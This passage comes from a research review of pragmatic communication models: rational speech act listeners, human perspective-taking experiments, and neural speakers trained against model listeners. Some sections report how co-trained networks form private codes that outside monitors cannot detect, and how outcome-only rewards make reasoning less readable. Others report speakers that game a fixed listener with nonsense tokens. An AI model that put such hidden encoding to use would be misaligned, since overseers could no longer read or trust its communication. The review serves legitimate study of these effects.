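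Sikos and colleagues then ran a larger version, with 3,374 participants in the first experiment, and compared RSA with a literal listener that used salience as its prior. The literal listener did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87 for RSA. Without the easy cases, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52, respectively.

The critical displays had a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. On hearing "blue" or "boot", a pragmatic listener should lean towards the blue boot, because a speaker could have identified the mitt with "mitt" and the green boot with "green". The table shows the results of applying both models to the average salience figures from two of the experiments.

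| Experiment and word | Literal listener | RSA, α = 1 | People who chose the blue boot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, "blue" | 51% | 61% | 49% |
| First, "boot" | 58% | 67% | 46% |
| Second, "blue" | 54% | 64% | 64% |
| Second, "boot" | 50% | 60% | 45% |

Listeners matched RSA's predictions in one row out of four. Speakers asked to describe the blue mitt chose "mitt" over "blue" 94% of the time. RSA predicts 67% at α = 1 and 94% at an α of about 4.

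The result about speakers matters more for reranking. The pragmatic speaker S₁ chooses its words for a literal listener, so its words still work if the real listener is literal too. Problems arise when a speaker says less than a literal listener needs and relies on the listener to infer the rest.

The speakers could have produced this result without simulating a listener, by counting how many objects each word fits and picking the word with the lower count. Everyone in these games also sees the same three objects, so a speaker who considers only their own view will choose the same words as one who considers the listener's.

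### When the speaker sees more than the listener

*When do speakers take into account common ground?* (Horton and Keysar, 1996) reported an experiment that separated the two views. Common ground is the information that two people assume they share. The University of Edinburgh course page *Audience design* illustrates the experiment with a speaker who has to describe a triangle while a smaller one is also in view. Sometimes the partner can see the smaller triangle too, and sometimes only the speaker can. "The big triangle" makes sense in the first case, but in the second "the triangle" would do, because the partner sees only one.

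With unlimited time, speakers said "big" only when their partner could see both triangles. Under time pressure, their use of "big" no longer depended on what the partner could see. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers first plan an utterance without considering the listener, then check it for anything outside the common ground. This resembles reranking utterances from a base speaker that ignores the listener, except that people in a hurry may skip the check.

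Incentives to try harder can make speakers do worse. The Edinburgh page describes a 2012 experiment by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, who offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The speakers became more likely to say "big", which revealed the secret.

Listeners make a similar mistake. In a common version of the task, a partner who cannot see some of the objects asks for "the big star", and the participant first looks at the biggest star, which is hidden from the partner. Rubio-Fernandez, Berke and Jara-Ettinger argue in *Tracking minds in communication* that the task creates this failure. The partner follows a script, whereas ordinary people in the same role add details that prevent the confusion, such as "the big star at the top". The task also treats whatever the partner cannot see as unknown to the partner, although people often talk about things out of sight in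 daily life.

In a less artificial version, the listener is not told what the speaker can see. Rubio-Fernández and Jara-Ettinger, in *Joint inferences of speakers’ beliefs and referents based on how they speak*, model a listener who works out from one request which object the speaker means, what she knows about the display and what kinds of description she prefers. This is harder than the scripted version, but Rubio-Fernández and colleagues report that adults are good at it.

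Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2021), in *The Division of Labor in Communication*, explain why people might consider another person's perspective in one setting and neglect it in another. Considering it takes effort, and either party can make that effort. In their model, each person decides how much weight to give the other's perspective based on how much effort they expect the other to make. The best weight is often somewhere in the middle. On this account, a listener who looks at the wrong star has sensibly relied on the speaker to be specific, and the error arises because the scripted instructions are not specific enough.

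That defence works less well for Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers, who chose their own words. But their error was mild, because the extra word in "the big triangle" is unhelpful but doesn't stop a partner who sees only one triangle from finding it.

### Redundant words that speed up the search

Some extra words are useful, but plain RSA has trouble explaining why people often say "the blue star" when only one star is in view. A literal listener picks the star with probability 1 on hearing either "the star" or "the blue star", so the two phrases differ only in cost. If the colour word has cost c, the speaker uses the longer phrase e^(−αc) times as often as the shorter one, and so never more often.

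*The social basis of referential communication* (Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernández, 2022) proposes that speakers try to shorten the listener's search. Its Incremental Collaborative Efficiency (ICE) model simulates a listener who hears one word at a time while looking around the scene for the object. The model assumes that people can detect colour from the corner of the eye but must look directly at an object to identify its kind or material. On hearing "blue", the simulated listener can skip everything that isn't blue. "Plastic" helps much less, even when it rules out just as many objects.

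The model therefore predicts that people will add a redundant colour word more often in crowded scenes and less often when many objects share the target's colour. It also predicts that English speakers will do this more than Spanish speakers, because in Spanish the colour word usually follows the noun, and by then the listener may already have found the object. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *A computational model of reference production based on listener visual-search costs*, report that the model reproduced all three patterns in earlier data without any parameters fitted to them.

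In one new experiment, speakers gave higher ratings to descriptions that led listeners to the object faster, with a correlation of −0.88 between rating and search time. In another, people judged how natural various colour and material descriptions sounded. The ICE model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with these judgements, compared with 0.70 for a model that penalised long descriptions.

That comparison does not rule out every form of RSA, because a version with graded truth values can also favour redundant words. Suppose a listener treats "star" as 0.9 true of the star and 0.1 true of each of three other objects, perhaps because shapes are easy to misjudge at a glance. The listener then picks the star with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. If "blue" is 0.99 true of the star and 0.01 true of the others, "the blue star" raises that probability to more than 0.99, which may justify the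 extra word. But this version scores the phrase as a whole, so by itself it does not explain why English and Spanish speakers would differ.

It is harder to tell whether speakers simulate the listener's search or have learned which phrases work. People prefer the faster descriptions even when the experimenter mentions no listener, which looks like habit. But a fixed habit would not vary with the listener, and Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues cite studies in which speakers dropped redundant colour words when the listener could not see the objects or already knew which one the speaker meant, and used more of them with children.

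The ICE model also shows a limitation of the usual listener model, which predicts only the listener's final choice. Such a model scores "the star" and "the blue star" equally if both lead to the right object. For the score to be higher when the listener finds the object faster, it has to include the listener's time or effort. This is why speakers are trained on estimates of where listeners look.

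### Alerts that leave something out

The opposite strategy is to say less than a literal listener needs. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested it on people who had little time to interpret the message. Participants supervised four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed six readings for each drone, such as battery, altitude and wind speed, and these 24 numbers changed every 2.25 seconds. During each 17-second scene, three or four of them crossed a danger threshold, and the participant had to click on those. Nothing flashed or changed colour, so people could find a problem only by reading the numbers or understanding a spoken alert.

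Before each scene, participants got a briefing on some of the coming problems. It covered about 75% of them in ten scenes and about 30% in the other ten. The experiment recruited 120 people, and 114 remained after exclusions for poor data. Of these, 56 had an assistant that gave full alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. The other 58 had a planner based on RSA, which used what the briefing had covered to choose what to mention, when and in how much detail. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner could shorten the alert to "battery low".

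A full alert took three of a scene's seven time slots and a short one took two. In one scene, the briefing had covered all three problems: drone 1's altitude, drone 2's battery and drone 2's entry into a no-fly zone. The planner had time for three short alerts, "battery", "altitude" and "no-fly zone". The ordinary assistant described the first two problems in full and had no time left for the third.

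| | Planner | Full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems caught after a detailed briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems caught after a sparse briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Late problems caught | 89.5% | 47.3% |
| Scenes in which people found the assistant helpful | 92.9% | 83.8% |

People understood the short alerts well. Their first click after the alert was correct 92.7% of the time, whereas someone relying on the words alone would have been right 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, they had found a problem that fitted the alert in 95.3% of cases, compared with 97.9% for the planner's full alerts. People needed 620 milliseconds longer after the end of a short alert than after the end of a full one, because they had to work out the missing part. But the short alerts ended more than a second sooner, so people clicked about half a second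 earlier, measured from the start of the alert.

The gap between 92.7% and 29% overstates how much people inferred from the briefing. The numbers stayed on the screen, so anyone who heard "battery low" could check four battery readings and click the one that looked dangerous. Das and colleagues controlled for the displayed value and found that the briefing still affected which reading people clicked first. Before each scene, participants had marked whether they expected trouble at each reading, answering "no", "maybe" or "yes". Each step from "no" towards "yes" raised the odds of a first click on that reading by 58%.

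The planner's overall lead did not come mainly from short alerts either. Das and colleagues caution that its choice of problems, timing and wording all varied together, but their published schedules allow a rough separation. Of the planner's 21 short alerts, 15 came in scenes with a detailed briefing, where its lead was small and not statistically significant. In scenes with a sparse briefing, it led by 11.5 points, and 17 of its 23 alerts were full ones. Its advantage in those scenes came largely from skipping problems that the briefing had covered. Over all scenes, it gave alerts for 94% of the problems missing from the briefing, against 38% for the ordinary assistant. Das and colleagues had predicted that people who already knew most would gain most, the reverse of what they found.

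The planner's users did not report that the task was more mentally demanding or frustrating, though one complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". Their picture of the scene afterwards was also no more accurate. The planner's brief answers helped them act in time, but may not be enough for someone who must later explain what happened or hand over to a colleague.

The planner's estimate of what each participant knew was accurate because the researchers had written the briefings, and participants remembered them in about nine trials out of ten. Outside the laboratory, an assistant would have to guess what its user had noticed and remembered, and if it guessed wrong, "battery low" could send someone to the wrong drone. The reference games give speakers similar help by supplying the words and letting both parties see what each word fits. These experiments can show how people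 choose and complete messages under such conditions, but not whether people will understand a machine that writes its own candidate sentences and ranks them with a learned, imperfect listener model.

### When people think the speaker is a machine

Everyone in the drone experiment knew that the assistant was an AI, so we cannot tell from the results whether that belief changed how people listened. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) tested this in *Capable but not cooperative?*, using an untimed reference game. They told 40 people that ChatGPT had sent the messages. In one display, the message "red" fitted both a red square and a red circle. The speaker could have said "circle" but had no word for "square", so a pragmatic listener should favour the square.

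With ChatGPT as the speaker, participants gave the intended object an average of 60.4 points out of 100. Taking the message literally would mean giving it 50. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people gave it 70.8 points when they believed the speaker was an adult and 56.8 when they believed it was a four-year-old child. The inference beyond the literal meaning was therefore about half as strong for ChatGPT as for an adult.

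Doubts about ChatGPT's ability do not seem to explain the difference. When asked afterwards how likely it was that ChatGPT could do the reasoning needed to choose the best message, participants gave an average rating of 4.05 out of 5, and many who gave the top rating had taken its messages literally. Mayn and colleagues suggest that people may believe a program can choose the most helpful word without expecting it to do so. Some participants may not have thought of the inference until the questionnaire explained it. The comparison is imperfect because the adult and child figures come from a separate study. The participants also had little experience with ChatGPT, so people who use such systems every day might respond differently.

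How experimenters present the machine may also matter. Mayn and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peña and others in which speakers paid less attention to a computer's view than to a person's, until the researchers described the computer as a partner with a shared goal. Das and colleagues presented their assistant similarly, with a fictional mission control briefing it and the participant together. They suggest that this shared briefing may be why people completed its messages so readily, even though participants rated the planner as no more competent or trustworthy than the ordinary assistant. Repeating the drone task but telling half the participants that a person was speaking would test how much that belief matters.

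## Experiments in which the listener is another model

The games in the previous section gave people a few words to choose from. To study speakers that write their own sentences, researchers often make the listener a neural network too. One network describes a picture and another tries to pick it out, so a computer can easily run thousands of rounds. Researchers can also control exactly what the listener knows by choosing its training data, which is impossible with a human volunteer. They can copy the listener into the speaker to see how much better the speaker would do with a perfect model of its listener.

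Some of these experiments test whether a speaker can learn what a particular partner understands. Others examine what happens when a speaker trains against a listener that gives confident answers to nonsense.

### Learning what a particular partner understands

Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, created listeners with different mixtures of languages. They machine-translated the English captions of photographs into nine other languages. Each listener had a vocabulary of 5,000 words, divided at random among the ten languages, so one might have thousands of Greek words, some Italian and hardly any English. In each game the speaker described one of ten similar photographs. It could write in all ten languages but was not told which ones the listener's vocabulary covered, and it had 20 games with each listener to infer this.

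The speaker reranked 50 candidate descriptions, five in each language. Its listener model gave the probability L(a | o, u, D) that the partner would pick photograph a from the set o given description u, where D is the record of the partner's choices so far. Training reduced −log L(a | o, u, D) for the photograph the partner picked, whether or not it was the right one. Before each prediction, the model adjusted its parameters in five small steps to fit D better. Zhu and colleagues trained the starting parameters so that these steps would produce good predictions for an unfamiliar partner, a technique called meta-learning. They used 80 listeners for training, 20 for validation and 20 for the final test.

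| How the speaker chose a description | Success with new partners |
|---|---|
| Highest probability under the base speaker | 37.4% |
| Fixed listener model | 42.8% |
| Listener model that adapts to the partner | 58.2% |
| Copy of the partner as the listener model | 91.2% |

Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The result with a copy of the partner shows that the list usually contained a description the partner could understand. Imperfect ranking therefore lowered the adaptive speaker's success rate by 33 percentage points, far more than the 9 points lost even with a perfect listener model. The fixed model was the listener the speaker had trained with, and its predictions stayed the same however often a partner failed to understand Lithuanian.

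Some of the adaptive model's lead may come from its training on 80 listeners. Measuring how much would require a model that trained on all 80 but ignored the current partner's choices, and Zhu and colleagues did not report one. However, the adaptive model's predictions became more accurate as a session went on, which experience with other listeners cannot explain.

In a second test, the listener carried out household tasks in a simulated home. The speaker could state the whole task, such as cooling a wine bottle and putting it on the table, or break it into smaller steps. If the listener went to the microwave, the speaker could infer that it did not understand "cool" and tell it to walk to the fridge. A penalty on costly instructions controlled how much detail the speaker gave. With little or no penalty, the speaker got more tasks done at lower cost than a speaker that chose the level of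 detail at random. With a large penalty, it mostly stated whole tasks and had no significant advantage. Random choice is a weak baseline, and the test did not include a fixed listener model for comparison.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) also uses repeated games. Its speaker and listener models receive the record of earlier rounds in their input, so they can adapt during a game without changing their parameters.

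The speaker in the multilingual game could already write captions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, studied a speaker that was still learning to do so, with a vocabulary of only 200 words. Its partner was a teacher, a listener network that had already learned from human captions. On hearing a description, the teacher chose a photograph, or declined if it was too unsure. If it was moderately sure, it also supplied a human caption for the speaker to learn from. Training combined three aims:

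maximise λ·(reward for correct choices) + (1 − λ)·(log probability of the teacher's captions) + (log probability of the teacher's choices)

The first two terms train the speaker, and λ sets the balance between them. The last term trains the speaker's listener model to predict what the teacher will choose. That model starts out knowing nothing, so using it immediately would add noise to the choice of words. Liu and colleagues therefore ranked candidates by

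score(u) = S_base(u)·L(t | u)^w

and raised w steadily from 0 to its final value during training. At w = 0 the listener model has no influence, at w = 1 it counts as much as the base speaker, and at w = 1,000 it decides almost everything. They trained some speakers on games with randomly chosen wrong pictures and others on games with wrong pictures that resembled the target.

| Speaker | Trained with random wrong pictures | Trained with similar wrong pictures |
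|---|---|---|
| No listener model | 81% | 81% |
| Listener model with w = 0 | 85% | 83% |
| Listener model with w = 1 | 88% | 85% |
| Listener model with w = 1,000 | 88% | 88% |
| Copy of the teacher with w = 1,000 | 89% | 87% |

The teacher scored 92% when given human captions, so there was little room for improvement. The best speakers gained seven points over the baseline, but two to four of those points appeared without ranking by the listener model and must come from other changes to the system, such as drawing several sentences and keeping the most probable. Ranking added the remaining three to five points. A copy of the teacher did about as well as the learned listener model, so a speaker can acquire a good enough listener model while it is learning to generate language. It is unclear how much delaying the use of the listener model helped, because Liu and colleagues reported no speaker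 that used it from the start.

The learned language did not deteriorate. A separate language model gave the descriptions higher fluency scores when the listener model's weight was above zero. The teacher's captions probably helped the speaker by keeping its language close to ordinary English.

In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, Takmaz, Brandizzi and colleagues (2023) paired a speaker model trained on conversations about photographs from five domains (food, appliances, indoor scenes, outdoor scenes and vehicles) with listener models each trained on only one of them. Given descriptions written by people, the listeners chose among six photographs and picked the right one 83% of the time in their own domain and 19% of the time in the others, barely above the 17% expected by chance.

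This speaker revises a single sentence instead of choosing from a list. Its listener model, the simulator, learned to predict each type of listener's choices by reducing −log L(a | u), where a is the photograph the listener chose. The speaker drafts a description, and the simulator predicts which picture the listener will choose. If that picture is not the target, the program works out how to change the speaker's internal encoding of the pictures to make the target more probable, and the speaker drafts again from the altered encoding. This repeats until the simulator predicts that the listener will choose the target or the program reaches its limit on attempts. The speaker's parameters stay frozen, so adapting to one listener does not make it worse at describing pictures to others.

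| Subject of the photographs | No simulator | Simulator of a listener that knows all five domains | Simulator of the actual type of listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener's own domain | 52.3% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| Another domain | 19.1% | 19.1% | 26.7% |

In domains the listener had not been trained on, only a simulator of that type of listener helped. For a listener trained only on food, the speaker described an outdoor scene with a pink food truck as "pink donuts". For one trained only on indoor scenes, it described a salad as "must bookshelves in the salad?" Takmaz and colleagues warn that people may not understand such sentences even when they work for artificial listeners.

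Even the adapted descriptions failed nearly three quarters of the time in unfamiliar domains. For some photographs, there may have been no description that would have led the listener to the right choice, whereas in the multilingual game there almost always was one. The simulator was also imperfect, predicting the listener's choice correctly 73% of the time in these domains, and that figure comes from ordinary descriptions. The speaker kept revising until the simulator predicted a correct choice, which favours descriptions that the simulator overrates, much as a longer list does in reranking.

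### Training against a fixed listener

The speakers above consult a listener model whenever they talk. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, instead trained a speaker to produce good descriptions in one pass. Training reduced

−log L(t | u) + C(u)

where L is a fixed listener model, t is the target and C(u) is a penalty on length. Nothing in this formula compares the speaker's words with human descriptions. The listener model had learned from such descriptions, and that was the speaker's only link to ordinary language.

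White and colleagues had access to the listener model's internals, so they could calculate how each word affected the probability of the target. A speaker without this information, which was told only whether the listener had chosen correctly, did no better than an ordinary captioner in a game with coloured shapes. It failed to learn at all in a harder game, in which it had to distinguish one patch of colour from two others.

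To test the speakers fairly, White and colleagues divided the training data into thirds. They used one third for the speaker and its internal listener, another for a listener that determined when to stop training, and the last for the listeners that graded the result. In the colour game, the speaker trained on the formula above succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the captioner. It also did better than a speaker that reranked five candidates.

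However, its wording was less like ordinary English. A language model trained on human descriptions of the colours gave a lower average probability to its words than to those of the captioner or the reranking speaker. White and colleagues could not tell whether the unusual wording was an acceptable new use of English or would confuse people. The grading listener, trained on separate data, could still identify colours from it, so the wording was not a code that worked only with the internal listener. But the colour game had only one grading listener, and it was the same kind of network as the internal one.

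### Private codes

The meanings of words are even less constrained when the listener learns along with the speaker. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017) reports that most languages invented by pairs of programs earned almost perfect rewards but were not interpretable.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested how far a speaker that starts from English drifts away from it. The speaker described one of two similar drawn scenes, many of which showed two children called Mike and Jenny. Most of the speakers were built on a captioner trained on human captions. Each speaker trained with a listener that was learning at the same time, and was then tested with two other listeners. One was a fixed network trained on human captions chosen to tell the scenes apart, and the other was a group of people, who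 made 400 choices for each speaker. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Speaker | Success with its training partner | With the fixed listener | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a code from scratch | 98% | not reported | 50% |
| Captioner with no game training | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| Captioner retrained on game rewards | 82% | 63% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original captioner | 79% | 77% | 69% |
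| Captioner trained on rewards and captions together | 94% | 71% | 71% |
| Reranker that scores sentences directly | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| Reranker with its own listener model | 83% | 84% | 86% |

People had to guess what the speaker that did best with its training partner was describing. All three methods that changed the captioner's parameters made it less useful to people than it was before game training, and the penalty reduced this loss without removing it. Both rerankers improved on the original captioner. They left it unchanged, drew 20 sentences from it and learned only which one to choose. The more successful reranker multiplied the captioner's probability by a listener model's, as in the product formula from the opening section, but learned its listener model from the game rewards.

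Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of language drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar, as when the captioner that was retrained without a penalty produced "it is camping camping". Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, as when a reranker used "tree" for the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between what the speaker expects an utterance to convey and what a person understands from it. A language model can detect strange grammar, and a captioner can detect a description that does not fit the picture. Pragmatic drift is harder to detect because the sentence may be grammatical and true of the target.

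To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target. When training changed only how the speaker chose among captions, its partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change how both networks processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the partner chose correctly, presumably because the pair had come to use the sentence to signal some other difference, such as the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. Giving weight to the base speaker's probability would not guard against this, because the sentence is ordinary.

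Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a score earned with a co-trained partner cannot reveal such a code. Suppose a speaker uses "red" and "blue" in the usual way. If it starts swapping the two words and its partner swaps them back before interpreting each message, the pair's score stays the same, but anyone else who hears the messages gets the colours wrong. The argument works for any consistent relabelling of messages. It fails if the listener is fixed, because the listener can no longer swap the words back. White and colleagues' speaker therefore had some reason to stay close to English.

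The proof concerns pairs of networks in which one writes an English explanation of a language model's internal activity and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the text. Denamganaï checked for a private code by giving the explanations to a reconstructing network that had never trained with the writing network. For one language model, the new network did no worse than the original reconstructing network, but for the other it did worse in some tests. Even without a private code, the explanations were not very informative. Another language model used them to pick a true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. It closed 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect ranking for one model and about 25% for the other, against at least 92% when it read the conversation itself. The writing network's training had never required an explanation to rule out close alternatives,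 much like that of a captioner that has never had to distinguish between two scenes.

The same freedom exists whenever a reward depends only on the final outcome. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied language models that write out their reasoning and earn a reward only for a correct answer. They trained three small models this way on school mathematics problems, five times each, and compared them with copies trained on worked solutions. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. For two of the three models, training on rewards made the reasoning harder to follow than training on solutions did. Models from separate runs with the same starting model also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning, so they had drifted in different directions. The third model could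 already solve most of the problems before training that it could solve afterwards, and its reasoning stayed about as readable under either method.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that training on outcomes allows unlimited drift, whereas training on worked solutions does not. They measure drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from human language, which grows without limit as the model's probability for even one human response approaches zero. A model could therefore drift far by this measure and still be readable. The experiments are better evidence that readability suffers in practice, though they cover only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

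### When the listener is certain about nonsense

A fixed listener prevents the pair from inventing a code, but the speaker can still find strings that happen to work on that listener. Wang and colleagues showed how this depends on the vocabulary. Their speakers described one of three coloured shapes in up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version, the speaker and listener could use only the 15 tokens found in the game's human-designed captions. In the other, they could use all 51,000 tokens of the language model GPT-2, although the listener's training captions still contained only words for shapes and colours.

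Every listener was at least 92% accurate on ordinary captions. Wang and colleagues trained a speaker against one of them, then tested the speaker on new games, first with the same listener and then with a held-out listener trained on different data.

| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, new games | Speaker's tokens that came from the game's captions |
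|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

Guessing would succeed 33% of the time. The speaker with the large vocabulary succeeded on unfamiliar pictures, but only with its own listener. Testing on new examples, the usual check in machine learning, would not have revealed this problem and would have ranked this speaker above the one with 15 tokens, by 94% to 90%. The small vocabulary only partly solved the problem, since success still fell by ten points with a held-out listener.

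The likely cause is how these networks represent words. A listener stores each token as a list of numbers, which start out random and change when the token appears in training. Tokens for shapes and colours acquire useful numbers this way, but almost all of the other 51,000 keep their random ones. The listener still processes these tokens like any others, and they may push it strongly towards one picture. Training the speaker in effect searches for tokens that push the listener towards the target. Another listener has different random numbers, so the same tokens push it in unrelated directions and its success falls to chance.

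The single listeners gave near-certain answers to the nonsense strings. Wang and colleagues' test was demanding because the strings came from a speaker that had learned to make that kind of listener confident.

The ensembles were much less certain about the nonsense because their members disagreed. The members had all learned what "blue circle" means from captions, and although they had seen different examples, those examples supported the same meaning. Nothing in their training determined what an unfamiliar token should mean, so each member's answer depended on its random initial weights and chance differences in training. How much the members agree therefore suggests whether the training data determined the answer. A single listener cannot provide this signal, because it may be equally confident whether or not the data determined its answer.

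A rough calculation suggests that an ensemble is much harder to fool than a single listener. Suppose each listener responds to an unfamiliar token by choosing one of the three pictures with certainty, independently of the other listeners. About 17,000 of the 51,000 tokens would then lead a single listener to the target. Only about one token would lead all members of an ensemble of ten to the target, and with 30 members there would almost certainly be none. A proper caption would still lead every listener to the target, so training that rewards the average of their answers favours it. Such training does not rule out nonsense altogether. On the same assumptions, more than 10³² of the roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens would fool all 30 listeners, though such strings are much harder to find.

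Wang and colleagues trained speakers against ensembles of 10, 20 and 30 listeners. The gap between the speakers' success with training listeners and with held-out listeners closed as the ensemble grew. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that came from the game's captions rose from 1% to 48%. The speaker still had not returned to English, since about half its tokens did not come from the captions and it often repeated itself. Compared with a speaker trained against one listener, its words as a whole were closer in meaning to the human-designed captions, but its first words were hardly any closer.

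Dropout averages variants of one network, which takes less computation than training several networks separately. With dropout, the listener still assigned nonsense almost as much confidence as the single listener did, even when Wang and colleagues switched off a larger share of the network. They do not explain the failure, but a plausible reason is that all the variants share the same stored numbers for each token, whereas separately trained networks each learn their own. If a strange token pushes the full network strongly towards the target, it will probably push most of the variants the same way.

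An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. If they all learned the same mistake from similar captions, they will agree on it and the speaker can exploit it. Experiments with model listeners therefore don't show whether ensembles also help when people have to follow the directions, which Zhao and colleagues tested.

### From model listeners to people

Experiments with model listeners are good for finding out why a speaker succeeds or fails, because the researcher can change one part of the system without changing the rest. Enlarging only the vocabulary showed that its size was one cause of the failure with held-out listeners. Replacing an imperfect listener model with a copy of the partner showed that ranking was the main weakness in the multilingual game. Neither experiment would be possible with people, because researchers cannot remove a person's knowledge of all but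 15 words or copy a person's mind for the speaker to use.

A high score with a model listener is much weaker evidence that people will understand the speaker, even if the listener is held out. In the colour game, descriptions from the speaker trained by White and colleagues scored higher with the grading listener than descriptions people had written for each other. This doesn't show that the speaker describes colours better than people do because, as White and colleagues point out, the grader only approximates a human listener and may misunderstand descriptions that a person would find clear. A speaker trained on a similar network can learn to avoid those descriptions, whereas people have no reason to.

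The fixed listener in the experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues can be compared directly with people. When it was held out from the speakers' training, its results were a fairly good guide to people's results, as the table of speakers shows. Lazaridou and colleagues then retrained some of the speakers using rewards from the fixed listener.

| Speaker | With the fixed listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
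| Human captions chosen to distinguish the scenes | 82% | 87% |
| Reranker that scores sentences directly, trained on the fixed listener | 93% | 86% |
| Reranker with its own listener model, trained on the fixed listener | 88% | 87% |

With the fixed listener, the first reranker scored 11 points higher than the human captions and 5 points higher than the other reranker. With people, all three were about equal. The training did improve the first reranker's success rate with people, which had been 81% when it trained with a learning partner. But its success rate with the fixed listener rose by 12 points, more than twice as much. No fixed correction could convert the listener's results into people's, because the listener did worse than people on the human captions and better than people on the first reranker's.

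Checking a model listener against people once, on ordinary sentences, is therefore not enough. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o-mini as a listener in its text-based games, after a pilot study found that the model performed similarly to people. This is a reasonable way to save money when testing speakers that did not train on that listener. If a speaker did train on it, the model and people might no longer perform similarly, as happened with the fixed listener.

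Training on a model listener can still produce speakers that people understand better. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained a vision-language model to describe an object in a photograph. Their model listener, trained on about 17,000 recordings of people's eye movements, predicted where a person would look after each word. Some versions of the training rewarded the words that brought the predicted gaze closer to the object, or only those spoken before the gaze first reached it. With people as listeners, the success rate rose from 75.2% before training to as much as 80.0%, while the average length of a description fell from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0.

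Wright and Suhr also trained speakers on listeners that picked a location only after hearing the whole description. With people, those speakers succeeded up to 86% of the time, but their descriptions grew to as many as 24.4 words. When the reward depends only on the final choice, a speaker has no incentive to stop once the listener has found the object. Training on either kind of model listener improved the original speaker, but changed its descriptions in different ways.

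## Experiments in which people pick out the object described

Andreas and Klein built the first neural captioner with an explicit model of a listener and tested it on people. For each target scene, the system drew 100 captions from its base speaker and scored each by a weighted product of the speaker's and listener's probabilities. It was trained on 10,020 cartoon scenes with ordinary captions, so any contrast in its output had to come from this reranking. Online workers then saw the top-scoring caption with two scenes and chose the scene it described.

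To set λ, the weight given to the base speaker, Andreas and Klein collected ten captions for each of 100 pairs of scenes. People rated the English of every caption from 1 to 5 and tried to pick out the scene it described. Andreas and Klein used these answers to work out how well each value of λ would have done. Ignoring the base speaker (λ = 0) gave the highest success rate but clumsier English. At λ = 0.02, the average rating was 4.8, the same as for the base speaker alone, and the success rate was only slightly lower than at λ = 0.

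Such a small weight is enough because the probabilities of whole sentences differ widely. If one caption is a thousand times less probable than another under the base speaker, it needs a listener score only 15% higher to rank above it. A string of ten odd words, each a thousand times less probable than an ordinary word, would need a score four times as high.

Andreas and Klein drew 100 samples because longer lists had added little. The final test compared the reranker with two other speakers.

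| Speaker | All pairs | Pairs that differ by one object |
|---|---|---|
| Base speaker alone | 64% | 53% |
| Captioner trained to contrast pictures | 69% | 58% |
| Reranker | 81% | 68% |

People would pick correctly half the time by guessing, which makes the gaps look smaller than they are. If people either understood a caption or guessed, they understood the reranker's captions for 62% of all pairs and the base speaker's for 28%. For the pairs that differed by one object, the figures were 36% and 6%.

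The reranker changed its caption to suit the distractor, mentioning a baseball bat when a scene was paired with one picture and a snake when the same scene was paired with another. Andreas and Klein tried to teach this skill to a faster network by training it on the reranker's captions. The fast network succeeded on 69% of the development pairs, compared with 83% for the reranker and 66% for the base speaker, so most of the benefit was lost. They suggest that the randomly chosen training pairs may have been too easy to tell apart to teach it much.

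The test was easier because the networks received a list of the objects and actions in each scene and never had to recognise anything in a picture. Later systems worked from photographs. *Comprehension-guided referring expressions* (2017) describes two ways to use a learned comprehension model as a stand-in for people, one during training and the other when the system writes a description. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) warns that using the model during training can lead to language drift.

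### Vision-language models without a listener

Ma, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Are Not Pragmatically Competent in Referring Expression Generation*, tested whether people could find an object in a photograph from a description by a vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures. They collected 1,485 photographs, about two thirds of which contained several objects of the same kind. The model saw a red box around the target and had to describe the target so that someone else could identify it. A person then saw the photograph without the box and clicked on an object, or reported that several objects or none fitted the description.

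| Speaker | Success | Words that did not help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, standard request | 59.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief and think step by step | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked to be brief and given Grice's maxims | 63.5% | 62.4% |
| People, speaking | 92.2% | 9.2% |
| People, writing | 89.3% | 7.3% |

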